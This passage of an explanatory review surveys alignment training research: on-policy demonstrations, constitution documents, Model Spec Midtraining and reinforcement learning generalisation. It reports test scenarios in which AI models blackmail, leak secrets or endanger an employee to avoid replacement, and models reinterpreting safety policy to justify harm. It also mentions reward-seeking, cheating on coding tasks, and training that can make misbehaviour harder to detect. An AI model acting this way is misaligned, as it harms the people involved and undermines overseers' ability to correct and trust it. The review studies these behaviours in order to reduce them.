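Every example in the second row showed the AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet the rate fell by only seven points. These examples were Claude's ordinary responses, filtered for good behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues call them on-policy. To generate the examples with reasons, they added an instruction about ethics to Claude's prompt, then removed it before training. Claude wrote these examples too, but would rarely have done so without the instruction, and they worked much better.

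For the advice examples, Claude also rewrote each response while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Gains from the advice data are also more convincing evidence of general improvement, because the data doesn't resemble the test. Training directly on the blackmail-like scenarios lowered the test score but didn't improve the model in a broader automated audit. Such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit.

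### Documents about the intended values

Besides demonstrations of what to do in particular situations, a developer can train a model on documents that describe its intended values, written in the style of ordinary pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories described the blackmail scenario. The model also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chats. They suggest that chats about unfamiliar facts may train the assistant to make things up.

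*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested training on both documents and demonstrations. In its scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning reduced these rates to 48% and 14%. Training on documents and then demonstrations reduced them to 5% and 7%.

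They also compared documents that only stated five rules with documents that also explained the reasons for them. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policy to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%. Both additions improved behaviour overall.

### Why an example may not teach its reason

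Like the DPO loss, the SFT loss doesn't directly constrain what a model does outside the training data. So when several general rules fit the examples, the examples can't determine which one the model learns.

Li, Wichers and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expressed those preferences, for example choosing cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics, a difference that came from the documents because the chats were the same.

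Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. If every attempt that earns a reward also fits the wrong rule, a model's own attempts don't reveal the intended rule any better than demonstrations do.

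Emergent misalignment is evidence on the other side, because it shows that models can infer a general character from narrow examples without any explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that the advantage of documents shrank as they added demonstrations with written reasoning. With enough of these demonstrations, Qwen3-32B approached zero misalignment without the documents, although the test was then too easy to show any remaining difference.

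Rewards for good behaviour can also generalise widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as honesty and caution. These situations made up only 5% of the training. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than one that received ordinary training throughout, and its scores averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on coding tasks.

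These results don't show whether rewards work better than demonstrations, because the comparison model had no equivalent SFT on the same situations. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning, but they give no matched figures. They found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that the model kept improving during it. More variety in the reinforcement learning tasks also helped. Behaviour in the blackmail-type tests improved faster when they added descriptions of tools to the tasks, even though the tools were of no use there.

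All these studies measure behaviour in a limited set of situations. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with several of these methods, scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran new simulations on 14 frontier models from six developers, including Opus 4.5 and five other Claude models, to look for harmful actions that the earlier tests might not reveal (Anthropic, 2026).
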